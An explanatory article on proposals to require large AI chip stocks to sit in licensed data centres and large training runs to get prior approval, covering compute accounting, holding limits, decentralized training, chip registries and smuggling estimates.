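# Licensed Data Centres and Prior Approval of Large AI Training Runs

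## What the proposal is and how compute is counted

Licensed data centres and prior approval of training runs are the two parts of a proposed system for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Anyone with a large stock of AI chips would have to keep them in a licensed data centre, whose operator would have to check each large training job against a cap on computation before letting it start. Researchers have worked on versions of the idea since 2023, but no country runs the whole system. Some researchers want governments to know who is building the most powerful systems, while others want to stop any company or state from building an AI that humans could not control.

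An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training is the computation that sets those numbers, and inference is the use of the trained model, such as to answer a question. Both run on AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic that models need. Nvidia's H100 is the usual chip for comparison. A cluster is a group of chips with connections fast enough to share one job. A cloud provider owns clusters and rents out time on them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) prefer the wider term "compute provider", which includes companies such as Meta that supply computing power mostly to their own staff.

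Suppose a developer wants to train a large model on 10,000 H100s for 60 days. Under the proposed system, it may not buy the chips and install them in its own building without a licence, so it goes to a licensed facility. The operator establishes who the developer is, who owns it and whether it is acting for somebody else. The operator then asks what the job is and works out how much computation it will use. If the job exceeds the cap, the operator refuses it. If the job is below the cap but large enough to need a regulator's consent, the operator waits for that consent before releasing the chips. While the job runs, the operator keeps comparing the computation used with the amount approved. A developer that owns a licensed facility goes through the same steps, with its own training department as the customer.

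### Why the rules apply to chips

The proposal regulates training runs by how much computation they use, as a proxy for what the resulting model can do. Limiting abilities would be more direct, but nobody can reliably predict them before training, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that governments often learn of a model's abilities only after training or even after release, which is too late if someone can steal the model in the meantime. Computation can serve as a proxy because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. By Belfield's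 figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computation to train as its GPT-2.

Training compute is an imperfect measure of a model's ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a fixed cap allows a more capable model every year. They therefore propose banning some AI research as well, though they admit this is normally a bad idea. Some dangerous models are also small. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point to small specialised models that already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, and they leave those to other safeguards. A compute cap therefore addresses the risks of the largest general-purpose models, and it works only as long as compute and ability remain closely linked.

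Chips are a practical target for regulation because they are physical objects, as Balwit, then an employee of the AI developer Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argued in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2023. A chip can do only a finite and known number of operations per second, and manufacturers already mark advanced chips with unique numbers that are fairly hard to remove. Chips are also expensive. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s in 2025 at about $500,000, which makes the 10,000 in the example worth about $300 million.

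Few firms make AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) list the bottlenecks in *How to Catch a GPU*: the Dutch company ASML alone builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. In Belfield's comparison with nuclear supply, many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

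Few firms house them, either. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A licensing authority could therefore reach most of the world's capacity through five companies. The rest is harder, because a chip's owner may be known when its location is not. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner, but had identified the buildings that house only 15% of them. Epoch AI had looked only for large sites.

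Egan and Heim give another reason to prefer renting to owning. Once a chip is abroad, the exporter can't recall it or control its use, and a buyer can combine it with others to build a cluster. A cloud provider sees how much computing power each customer uses and can switch it off at any moment.

### Counting the computation

Two quantities are easy to confuse here. FLOP, short for floating-point operations, is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that a job uses. FLOP per second is the speed of a chip or a cluster. A cap on a training run limits the total, and a limit on how many chips may stand in one place limits the speed. One formula connects them:

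**FLOP = chips × speed × utilisation × seconds**

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second (990 trillion, in the 16-bit number format). Utilisation is the share of that peak that the chips deliver over the whole job. It is below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data or idle after a fault. Scher and colleagues assume 50%, and describe their assumptions as realistic but optimistic.

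The developer in the example has 10,000 chips that each peak at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, for a combined peak of 10¹⁹. At half that rate, 5 × 10¹⁸, a run of sixty days (about 5.2 million seconds) uses about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is slightly more than Belfield's figure for GPT-4 (2 × 10²⁵) and about a quarter of the 10²⁶ threshold that several governments have used in their rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines large-scale computing as the amount that thousands of high-end chips can do over several months, and the run fits that definition too.

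An operator can do this calculation from its own invoices. Cloud firms bill by the chip-hour, and Egan and Heim point out that chip-hours convert directly into FLOP, so the operator does not need to look at the customer's code or data. One H100 running for an hour at 50% utilisation does 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the job above takes 14.4 million chip-hours.

Utilisation is the least certain term in the calculation. The operator knows the number of chips and the hours exactly, and gets the speed from the manufacturer's data sheet, but how hard the chips worked depends on the customer's software. The same booking yields 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilisation and 5.2 × 10²⁵ at 100%, which no real job sustains. An operator that wants to be sure of staying under a cap can count every booked hour at full speed, but it will then turn away some jobs that would have fitted.

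Number format can change the count by another factor of two. An H100 does roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and developers increasingly train in 8-bit. Scher and colleagues count either the operations in the format used or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that developers can't lower a run's count by changing format. Format also matters when comparing published estimates. Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP assumes 8-bit arithmetic; at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second the time is nearly 15 days.

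US export rules adjust for number length by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers in bits. The result, total processing performance or TPP, is 15,840 for an H100 (990 × 16). It is the same in 8-bit arithmetic because the speed doubles as the length halves. Dividing another chip's TPP by 15,840 gives its size in H100-equivalents, so a regulator can add up chips of different makes. The measure leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips. Scher and colleagues accept that memory also affects training but judge that it matters less than raw speed.

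Two terms in the formula need a legal definition as well as a number. "Chips" has to mean every chip used in the run, including those in separate, linked data centres, or a developer could halve its count by splitting the run between two sites. "Seconds" has to cover the whole run, including pauses and restarts. Scher and colleagues define a training run broadly enough to include fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but they set a separate, lower limit for further training of models that predate the agreement.

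### What each rule does alone and with the other

If a country adopted only the location rule, every large cluster would be at a known address, but its operator could still train anything a customer paid for. If it adopted only the run rule, honest operators would turn away oversized jobs, but a developer determined to exceed the cap would buy its own chips and install them in a warehouse that nobody inspected.

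With both rules in force, the run rule limits what honest sites may do, and the location rule limits how much computing power a cheat can use. A developer that could hide only 1,000 H100s would need 600 days to perform the 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP that 10,000 perform in 60. With 100 chips, it would need more than 16 years. The time a cheat needs to reach the cap is the cap divided by the speed of the largest cluster it can hide, so the cap and the permitted size of an unlicensed stock have to be set together.

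These times assume that small stocks stay separate, and that assumption is getting weaker. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) examines proposals to prevent large runs by slowing the connections between chips. It cites Google DeepMind research in which large-scale training spread over separate machines needed two orders of magnitude less communication bandwidth, and concludes that limits on connections should be used only alongside measures that track or cap total computation over time. That is a good argument for having both rules, because better software can get around a limit on connections, but the chips still have to do the computation.

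The run rule also helps the search for cheats by ruling out known chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two main ways to show that a set of chips is not part of a large training run. One is to make the chips incapable of it, for example by putting them in small groups with slow outside connections. The other is to account for enough of their computing time, with operators keeping a register of the jobs on their machines. Licensed operators that get approval for each large job in advance would already have much of that register.

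Enforcement is weakest outside the licensed sites. Koopmanschap and Barten divide it into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, bringing new chips into them, and finding hidden chips. They expect the first two to stay feasible even if a dangerous training run comes to need far fewer chips, because in the worst case inspectors can shut down a known facility and governments can halt production at a handful of factories. Finding hidden chips gets harder as the number needed falls, until the building that holds them looks like any other. They consider only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or national sovereignty, so their judgement is probably somewhat optimistic.

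### How the idea developed

The early proposals aimed to track chips and large training runs. Balwit suggested keeping a register of changes in chip ownership and requiring anyone holding many chips to "preregister" large training runs. The developer, the data centre or both would declare what they meant to train, what safety measures were in place and which tests they planned. The same year, Egan and Heim proposed adapting banking's know-your-customer checks. Cloud firms would identify any customer whose job passed a threshold and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold around the computation used to train GPT-4.

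Heim and colleagues then proposed a larger role for cloud firms. Besides keeping records and securing their sites, firms would verify what customers were doing and cut off those who broke the rules. The paper's main technical claim is that firms can tell how much computation a job has used, and probably whether it is training or inference, from data they mostly already hold for billing and similar purposes. They can't determine finer details, such as what data went into the model, without access to the customer's code.

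Under Belfield's proposal, developers would begin by notifying the government of planned runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval in advance, as they would for a rocket launch or certain high-risk biological experiments. An international agency would certify each country's regime, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips.

The MIRI draft of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, centres on the location rule. It aims instead to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would have 120 days to bring every cluster above a small size into declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement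 does not exist.

| Proposal | Who checks | What is capped | Where chips may sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balwit (2023) | Keeper of the chip register, from declarations by developers, data centres or both | No fixed cap; large runs must meet safety standards | Anywhere on the register, ideally in countries that enforce the rules |
| Egan and Heim (2023) | Cloud firms, reporting to the US government | No cap; a FLOP threshold triggers the customer check | No rule |
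| Heim and colleagues (2024) | Compute providers, including in-house ones | No fixed cap; providers may refuse customers who break the rules | No rule |
| Belfield (2024) | National regulators, under an international agency | No fixed cap; the largest runs need approval in advance | Only countries with a certified regime may import advanced chips |
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | US and Chinese inspectors on site, with an international technical body | Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP banned; approval needed from 10²² | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents only in declared facilities |

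Koopmanschap and Barten compared a wider set of eight proposals for international agreements, most of them from 2025. Four include approval before training, and two include customer checks by compute providers. Only the MIRI draft would consolidate chips in monitored facilities, and none of the eight combines all three measures. The complete system combines measures from different proposals, and nobody has yet published a design in which they were made to work together.

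### What exists in law

Only parts of the system have legal force, and the closest existing rules are US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office of the US Commerce Department, attaches conditions to the status it grants to approved data centre operators. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, checked in August 2026, these operators need BIS authorisation before they train certain models outside a list of named countries, or rent out chips for training such models to a customer headquartered outside those countries. The condition covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations whose developers keep the parameters private, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). It requires operators to ask permission but sets no upper limit on the size of a run. Some approved operators may also put no more than 7% of their AI computing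 power in any single country off the list.

That class of model dates from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, whose status is uncertain. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce some of the rule's new requirements, according to a June 2026 article on the legal news site Mondaq, but an older licence requirement for exporting advanced chips to companies headquartered in China remains in force. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warns companies not to rely on this leniency long term, since this or a later administration could start enforcing the rule again. It adds that the government has in practice imposed many of the same customer checks through bilateral deals and individual approvals.

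Customer checks also appear in a US rule on chip exports to China, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. To qualify for a licence, the exporter must show that the company receiving the chips will apply rigorous know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote use. The rule applies to the foreign recipient only through the conditions of the exporter's licence.

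## Deciding which chips and sites need a licence

A licensing law has to specify which chips it covers, how many of them an owner may keep without a licence, and when chips in different buildings are counted together. These choices depend on one another. For example, a limit of 1,000 chips per building restricts a developer far less if several buildings can train one model together.

### Which chips count

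US export law already has a usable definition of advanced AI hardware. Entry 3A090 on the Commerce Department's control list covers advanced AI processors, chiefly by their TPP, and entry 4A090 covers the servers that contain them. BIS's interim final rule on remote access, released on 16 November 2026, applies to both entries except 3A090.c, which covers memory chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The definition seems to work. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, a study of chips that could prove to inspectors what they have been computing, Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue that the October 2023 revision of 3A090 covered the right products, because buyers who had been getting round the rule legally then turned to smuggling.

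TPP leaves out memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write its memory, which is the bottleneck for some work. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a problem, and the training software then adjusts the parameters to favour the better ones. Memory limits how fast a chip can generate the attempts, so this stage takes more chip time than adjusting the parameters, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). In INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run that Prime Intellect spread over more than 800 machines, generating the attempts took four times as much computation as adjusting the parameters. Scher and colleagues judge that speed matters more than memory, which is reasonable for the first stage of training but weaker for reinforcement learning. A cautious rule-writer could cover any chip that exceeds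 either a TPP threshold or a bandwidth threshold.

Scher and colleagues also avoid listing covered chips. They see no sharp line between AI chips and other processors, so they count any hardware that an owner could configure to train or run AI models, and they apply the limit to the total. A gaming card with a third of an H100's speed counts as a third of an H100, so an owner may keep 48 of them under a limit of 16 H100 equivalents. The regulator therefore does not have to amend a list whenever a manufacturer releases a product. The limit also covers some owners with no interest in AI, such as an animation studio with several racks of graphics cards.

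Consumer graphics cards are the hardest case. Aarne and Petrie note that Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically weaker at AI work than its data-centre chips, and are arguably better value. They would still probably exempt gaming cards, because inspectors and intelligence agencies would soon notice a state or large company using them at scale, and governments could not practically recall the cards people already own. As a condition of the exemption, governments would have to make reasonable efforts to limit the cards' usefulness for large-scale computing and to stop any one buyer from stockpiling them. Distributors might, for instance, have to document that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary customers.

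Volunteers have already trained models on such cards. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a run that volunteers finished in 22 days on consumer hardware, and that would have taken more than three months on a server with eight V100s, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2017. The run was tiny by current standards, so it does little to weaken the case for letting people buy and own the cards freely, but it does suggest that the exemption should end once somebody uses a large number of them on one job. Counting total capacity has that effect, because it requires a licence for a warehouse with 500 cards but not for a gamer with one.

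### How many chips may sit in one place

The MIRI draft sets the holding limit at 16 H100-equivalents. At 50% utilisation, 16 H100s perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. They would take about two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP, where the draft begins to require approval, and four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where it bans runs. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the run that produced xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, would take them nearly 2,000 years. Using 8-bit arithmetic would halve these times.

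Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 as a compromise. Very few individuals own that many chips, and nobody would exceed the limit with a few old gaming consoles, but it is still low enough to make a banned run impractical. They expect even this limit to be hard to enforce, which is partly why they didn't set it lower, but they accept that it might have to fall to 8.

One critic objects that a limit of 16 H100s is too low. The critic argues that the largest existing runs have caused no catastrophe, so unlicensed owners need not be kept 2,000 years away from matching them. The critic would accept about 50 years, after allowing for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, and so would set the limit at 64 H100s.

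The drafters replied that most of the disagreement comes from their cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 16 chips reach in four years and 64 chips in one. They set it low because models trained slightly above it are already close to the frontier. They put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴. The limit also has to allow for better algorithms. At the threefold yearly improvement that the draft cites, the critic's tenfold allowance would run out in about two years. It has to remain effective when small sites work together, too, since four sites of 16 chips have the same combined speed as one site of 64.

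Two other proposals from 2025, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten list, support the drafters on this point. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would regulate clusters from 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 100 H100s. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would start at 10¹⁸, or about 1,000. Both would ban training runs only above 10²⁷ FLOP. At 50% utilisation, the largest unregulated cluster would take about 630 years to reach the ban under *A Narrow Path*, 63 years under *Keep the Future Human* and four years under the MIRI draft. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 is therefore the most lenient of the three relative to its training cap.

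The table shows how the times change with the size of an unlicensed stock, again at 50% utilisation.

| H100s held | Cost at 2025 prices | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $500,000 | 2 weeks | 4 years | 1,980 years |
| 100 | $3 million | 2 days | 8 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 6 hours | 23 days | 32 years |

With a limit of 100 chips, one owner could pass the MIRI cap within a year. With a limit of 1,000, one owner could complete a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in about three months. A limit that high makes sense only alongside a much higher cap.

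The costs give a rough idea of who would need a licence at each threshold. AI servers commonly hold eight chips, and Scher and colleagues give three such servers in one building as an example of a cluster above their limit. That limit would cover university departments, start-ups that train on their own machines, and hospitals whose researchers build models from patients' scans. With a limit of 100 chips, most hospitals and single departments would probably not need a licence, but a shared university cluster might. Koopmanschap and Barten mention a small university cluster that draws 0.5 megawatts, enough to power about 500 H100s if it held nothing else. A limit of 1,000 chips would mainly cover cloud firms, the larger supercomputing centres and companies that train large models.

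A lower limit also gives inspectors more places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, the power that 10,000 H100s need. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s. Many of those hold no AI chips, but someone has to confirm that. Satellites are also less useful for identifying smaller sites. A site with 10,000 chips has conspicuous cooling equipment, but one with 1,000 uses the same kind of chillers as hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

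The US government's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included a small-quantity exemption that let each recipient receive chips totalling 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s, or more than 100 times the MIRI limit, and BIS considered such amounts no significant risk to national security. The exemption limited only yearly deliveries, so an owner could build up a large stock over several years. BIS formally rescinded the whole rule in November 2026, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports.

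### Training one model at distant sites

A limit on each site works only to the extent that it is hard to train one model across several sites. In ordinary training, the chips exchange updates to the model's parameters after every batch of data, which requires the fast connections of a data centre. Epoch AI calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way over home connections, with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, would take about 5,000 years.

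Researchers have found ways to send much less data. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model, for up to 500 steps in the original experiments, and then shares the changes. The sites can also store each change in fewer bits, or send only the largest ones. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, combined these techniques to train a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. This seems to be the largest such run completed by late 2026. In each round, up to 20 sites trained for 20 minutes, compressed their changes more than 146-fold and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging them. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did so during the run. A scoring system filtered out poor contributions.

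A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training data. By that rule, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, half the MIRI cap and about a thousandth of Grok 4's computation. It performs roughly as well as an older model of the same size trained in a data centre. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023. Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparison is not fully controlled, because the two models were trained on different data.

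Another approach divides the model itself, so that no machine has to hold all of it. The machines must then constantly exchange intermediate results, and *Subspace Networks* (2025) describes a way to compress these about a hundredfold. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) applies compression to the related problem of dividing a long text between machines. Both methods match the quality of centralised training, but on much smaller models. The largest model in these experiments has 107 billion parameters and comes from *DiLoCoX* (2025), which trained it on clusters joined by connections of one gigabit per second.

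| Experiment | Parameters | Sites and chips | Connection between sites | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 sites, 8 H100s each | Internet | Chips busy 82% of the time |
| *Subspace Networks* | 8 billion | 8 machines in 4 regions, 64 small chips | As slow as 60 Mbit/s | Quality on a par with centralised training |
| *DiLoCoX* | 107 billion | Separate clusters | 1 Gbit/s | Training still converged |
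| Lidin and colleagues | 72 billion | Up to 20 sites, at least 8 B200s each | 500 Mbit/s down, 110 Mbit/s up | Chips busy 94.5% of the time |
| *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* | 0.8 billion | 8 A100s | 300 Mbit/s | Matched centralised quality; over 20 times slower without compression |

Sites now spend little time idle, at least when there are 20 of them. The larger problem is that copies of the model drift apart when they train separately, which lowers quality. Epoch AI reports that a developer needs 1.5 times as much computation to get the same model from eight sites as from one. Extending that trend to 10,000 sites gives a factor of six. Newer methods may reduce this loss of quality. *SPICE* (November 2026) limits it by having each site send fewer numbers to more of the other sites.

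Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of chips will limit internet-based training runs, and that slow connections are unlikely to do so soon. These runs grew about 20-fold a year from 2020 to 2025, against fivefold for the largest runs in data centres. At those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough hardware this decade. It compares them with Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research. At its peak, Folding@home could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train a model like GPT-4 but well short of today's frontier. In April, *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), published by the blockchain services company BlockEden.xyz, described plans for a trillion-parameter model on the network behind Covenant-72B,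 but no finished model seems to have followed.

The MIRI draft's holding limit lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s. INTELLECT-1 used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, enough to need approval under the draft, yet none of its sites needed more than eight H100s. The Covenant-72B sites were slightly over the limit, because eight B200s amount to about 18 H100-equivalents.

Based on Epoch AI's figure for lost quality, finishing a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP within a year would take roughly 12,000 cooperating unlicensed sites with a limit of 16 H100s per site, 1,300 with a limit of 100, and 70 with a limit of 1,000. These estimates extend the trend far beyond anything researchers have tested, but a moderate error would not close the gap between 70 sites and 12,000. A group of about 70 owners trained Covenant-72B. The limit of 16 therefore gives good protection against a run at today's frontier, but little against runs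 that exceed the 10²⁴ cap, since about six sites could reach that cap in a year.

### When separate sites count as one

Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if they share a location, if the connections between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on the same job. They chose the bandwidth figure because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so it would not group chips in separate homes. It could group chips in different university buildings, where departments may share a fast campus network, and several stocks below the limit would then need a licence together.

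After the experiments above, bandwidth can no longer be the only criterion, although an inspector can measure it before any job starts. The internet connections in those runs were far slower than 25 gigabits per second, so a regulator would have counted the sites as one only under the condition about working on the same job. That condition describes the danger accurately, but a regulator can apply it only when it knows what each site is computing, and operators of small unlicensed sites don't report that. In a run open to anyone, the owners may not know each other, so common ownership would be a poor substitute.

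The November 2026 US rule also relies on joint activity. It adds up the computing power that a restricted customer receives across "linked data centers", with a threshold of 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s). National Law Review describes these as sites that share computing resources or workloads, and Katten adds digitally linked sites that balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. This wording suits cloud firms, which knowingly do all of these things as a matter of routine, but it may be too broad for a holding limit. For example, a retail chain with a few chips in each shop and a shared backup system replicates data between sites, though it has no intention of training a model on those chips. A definition for small owners could cover only sites that share a training job, which would exclude shared backups.

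Linking the parts of a training run also matters at licensed sites, because the run's size is the total of those parts. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers a single company training one model across large sites with a combined power supply of 10 gigawatts, which would allow a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times Grok 4's. Each site would already be licensed, and the company would only have to add up its own figures. Calculating the total is harder when a run is split among several operators. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 100,000 H100s spread across 20 data centres, and predicts that a state could easily afford this even if it raised costs by 30%. Operators therefore need to be able to tell when separate bookings belong to the same run.

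*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, lists several responses in case training across small permitted clusters becomes dangerous. The mildest is to cap each cluster's memory. Under DiLoCo, every site holds a full copy of the model. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft permits have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, which is too little for a model with a trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, that model takes up 2,000 gigabytes before any working data. A limit on speed alone would not reliably keep such a model out, because another chip might combine modest speed with a large memory. Methods like that of *Subspace Networks* could get around the cap by dividing the model between sites. So far they have worked only on models of around 8 billion parameters, so the cap would be useful now but might not be later.

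If a memory ceiling failed, governments could lower the holding limit, but *The Closing Window* warns that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic between sites, or give the job to intelligence agencies. As a cheaper preparation, Aarne and Petrie suggest setting the threshold at which owners must register data-centre chips well below the one at which heavier oversight starts. Registration costs little, and the regulator would know where the small stocks are if it later had to bring them under the licence.

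## Bringing existing chips into licensed sites

Millions of chips would already be in use when a licensing law took effect. Owners would first declare what they hold, and the regulator would compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records. It would then license the existing large sites and move, buy, disable or exempt the remaining chips. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would have to look for undeclared chips.

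### How many chips exist and who has them

No government publishes a count of AI chips, so the best figures come from Epoch AI. Epoch divides chip companies' reported revenue by estimated prices, then assigns the chips to buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending. In January 2026 its total passed 15 million H100-equivalents, which need more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch's ownership data, which run to the end of 2025, put the total at 20.2 million, the figure Koopmanschap and Barten use.

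The true figure is probably higher, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out manufacturers' unsold inventory and the stock has kept growing since 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. It also publishes ranges for some owners, such as 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents for Google's own chips, with a central estimate of almost 4 million.

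Epoch AI estimates that five companies own 71% of this computing power, and that Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. They think investigators could trace many of these, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

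Some of the missing chips are smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of US export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 of these, about the lower end of the range. The upper end depends on how much smuggling goes undetected. An earlier estimate for 2024 alone, reported in CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips.

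Trade statistics give a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices of about $31,000 each, or fewer after including the cost of the rest of each server. A mismatch like this can also have innocent causes, such as goods passing through a third country.

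The median estimate of smuggled chips is about 3% of the world stock, with a range of 1.4% to 8%. If China joined an agreement and declared these chips honestly, they would no longer be missing from the records. Still, the figures show how many chips can go missing while a major government is trying to prevent it.

### Declaring holdings and checking the declarations

Each owner would register the number of its chips, their serial numbers and their address, and update the entry after every sale or move. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates such a registry as highly feasible within a year. Inspectors would visit the declared sites and look for a random sample of the chips.

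Random sampling works well for detecting false entries. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 chips but has secretly moved 100 elsewhere. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Sampling cannot reveal chips the operator never declared, so the regulator needs an independent list to find those.

Aarne and Petrie propose a census of chips based on manufacturers' sales records and any registries that governments already keep. They expect it to reach very high coverage fairly easily, because a small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips and export controls already require those companies to keep records. Every chip sold would have to match a declaration, a distributor's unsold stock or proof of destruction. Proof of destruction matters because an owner could otherwise report working chips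 as scrap. For chips with built-in monitoring hardware, Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility that destroys them, and the same rule would suit older chips.

Sales records become less reliable after the first sale. Nvidia often sells through server manufacturers and distributors, so its records may not name the final owner, and the regulator has to trace each chip through several companies. Aarne and Petrie also warn that a government could pressure companies under its jurisdiction to falsify records. They therefore doubt that any census could prove that a state has no secret data centre.

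Serial numbers can be forged as well. In written testimony to a US House committee, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies described smugglers who learned of an upcoming inspection, copied the serial numbers of servers already in China, and attached them to other machines. Inspectors can make this harder by checking the chip itself instead of the label. An H100 contains a private cryptographic key, which it could use to prove its identity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expresses doubt that existing chips would protect their keys against a well-resourced state, but most smugglers are not that capable.

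### Large sites stay and small stocks move

Most computing power would not have to move, because the MIRI draft lets large data centres stay in place and in private hands, supervised by their own government and an international agency. If Anyone Builds It, a website with notes on a version of the draft, explains that monitoring would confirm that the chips do either no AI work or only permitted work, such as running old models. If inspectors could not establish this, the operator would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they were off.

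The draft's 120 days may not be long enough to move chips out of small clusters. According to the notes, governments will probably locate the large data centres within days or weeks, but moving chips could take longer because the receiving sites may need more space. If 2% of the world's stock sat in clusters too small to license in place, about 400,000 chips would have to move, and the receiving sites would need about 400 megawatts to power them. Existing data centres could take some of these chips, but probably not all of them within 120 days.

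The notes also suggest a staged timetable. Sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would come in during the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 during the next 30, and smaller ones later. This would match the deadlines to what inspectors can check, much as the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other states could not reliably detect them. But owners of small stocks, which are the easiest to hide, would get the most time to hide them. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring all owners to declare their chips in the first few weeks and staggering only the moves.

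The table compares ways of treating the older chips.

| Treatment | Who pays | Risk that remains | How long the risk lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration in place | Owner for the paperwork, state for inspections | Owner can still run any job, alone or with other sites | Until the chips retire or move |
| Deadline to move | Owner for transport and hosting, unless the state helps | Chips disappear before the deadline or in transit | Months, plus any time needed to build space |
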